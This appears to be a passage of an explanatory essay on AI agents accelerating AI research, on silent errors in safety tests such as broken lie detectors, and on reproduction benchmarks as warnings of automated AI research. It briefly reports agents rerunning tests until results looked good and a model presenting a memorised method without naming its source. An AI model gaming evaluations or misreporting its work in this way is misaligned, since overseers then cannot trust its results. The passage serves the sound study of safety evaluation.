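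He may have been describing newer models or a later period than the October assessment. AI could also be important to many parts of the work without yet making the whole noticeably faster. But a company's chief has reasons to present its progress favourably, and the assessment was more systematic, so it deserves more weight until the company publishes new measurements.

Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It said that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI's work on research.

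A doubling is hard to explain by faster programming alone. If s = 10 and checking adds a tenth of the original time, implementation would have to take up two thirds of the original work. Agents at Anthropic may also be speeding up other parts, such as choosing and analysing experiments. METR measured the growth of capabilities rather than the time per project, so the formula gives only a rough comparison.

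### Why silent errors matter more in safety tests

When a detector finds no bad behaviour, the model may be well behaved or the detector may be broken. Suppose a company runs a lie detector on 400 conversations with a new model. Assume a working detector catches 80% of lies and never raises a false alarm, while a broken one reads from the wrong layer of the model and never flags anything.

| Model | Working detector | Broken detector |
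|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |
| Lies in 20 conversations | About 16 flagged | 0 flagged |

If the result is zero, the company can't tell which of three situations it is in. The program ran without errors and gave the result everyone hoped for, so nobody has much reason to look further. In capabilities research, by contrast, a bug often makes a new method score badly, so its developers look for the cause.

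Some bugs make a model look safer, but a faulty detector can also raise false alarms. People usually investigate false alarms because they can read the flagged conversations.

The 936 agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A mistake like this would be dangerous in a safety test. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a model that would give harmful answers to 10% of them. If 600 requests return an error and the program counts each error as a harmless answer, it finds about 40 harmful answers and reports a rate of 4%.

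Agents can also draw too strong a conclusion from a correct count. Maier reports that 68% of 552 summaries of studies with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. If a safety test found no lies in 50 conversations, the true rate of lying could still be as high as about 6%, even with a perfect detector.

Researchers can catch a broken detector by testing it on behaviour that is known to be bad. For example, they can train a model to lie, collect 20 of its lies and run the detector on them before using it on the new model. A detector that misses one lie in five would catch all 20 only about 1% of the time, and one that reads from the wrong layer would probably fail at once. Lies that a model was trained to tell may be easier to detect than lies that arise without such training, so passing this test shows only that the detector can work.

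A new defence will also look stronger than it is if an agent keeps rerunning the test until the attack rate looks low, as the InnovationEval models did with their training runs. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them would prevent this.

### Whether safety gains on capabilities

Researchers who make models safer and those who make them more capable use the same agents, so faster implementation helps both. It is unclear which group gains more.

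Many AI safety projects involve repeating a finding or testing a method on another model, and these gain the most from faster implementation. Many also need only small open-weight models, so researchers spend less of their time waiting for training. The 936-agent study suggests that agents are already good at some of this checking. Safety teams with few engineers may also have a long list of experiments they haven't had time to run.

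Faster implementation may help capabilities research more than safety research because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Agents do best when they can try many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Developers can often use a benchmark or training speed as that score, but nobody has a reliable score for whether a model is honest. The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher shows that researchers can score progress on some safety problems, but agents may improve the score without solving the problem.

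Large companies also have more computing power than most safety researchers and can use models before releasing them. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so they couldn't test the company's strongest abilities in this area. Such limits could slow outside safety researchers as well as outside developers of more capable models. They may also mean that Fable 5's result on InnovationEval understates what Anthropic's own staff can do.

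The time spent checking agents' work could determine whether safety or capabilities research speeds up more. Suppose implementation takes up half of safety work and 40% of capabilities work, and agents do it ten times faster. If checking adds 5% of the original total time to both, safety speeds up 1.67 times and capabilities 1.45 times. But if silent errors mean that checking adds 20% to safety work, safety speeds up only 1.33 times, less than capabilities. These inputs are also invented, but they show that better ways of checking agents' work could help safety more than faster programming would.

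Keeping the same relative speed may not be enough either. If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to finish the same work before a given level of capability arrives, so their work has to go twice as fast too. Even a perfect agent can't achieve that through faster implementation alone unless implementation takes up at least half of their work. They could also add staff or run more projects in parallel.

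The assessments of Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't settle the question, because they measure AI development and not the progress of safety research. A useful comparison would follow safety and capabilities projects that use the same agents, and record the time spent checking and the later corrections for both.

### Reproduction scores as a warning sign

AI that can replicate findings for safety researchers could also help AI develop more capable AI. OpenAI built PaperBench partly to measure how close models are to doing AI research on their own. Starace and colleagues set tasks that range from understanding a paper to running its experiments. These tasks are large parts of a researcher's job, and the same test can track how well each new model does them.

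Developers care how well agents reproduce research because AI that does its own research could advance faster than people can test it. Google DeepMind's October report lists the automation of machine learning research as a risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A rising reproduction score is an early sign of that risk, since an agent that can't rebuild a method from a clear description is unlikely to develop new ones reliably.

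A high score is harder to interpret. The CRUX agents managed all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. So the 93% that Qwen reports on PaperBench Code-Dev doesn't mean a model can do 93% of a researcher's work, and nobody ran the code that was scored.

How worrying a high score is depends partly on how AI advances. If most progress comes from new ideas and good judgement, people will remain a bottleneck even after agents master reproduction. If it comes mainly from testing many small changes against a clear measure, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the open-ended skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most for speeding up AI development.

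Memorisation can also make the warning misleading. GPT-6 Astra got the highest InnovationEval score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up didn't mention the source. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory. A developer using such tests as a warning needs a steady supply of papers newer than the model's training data.
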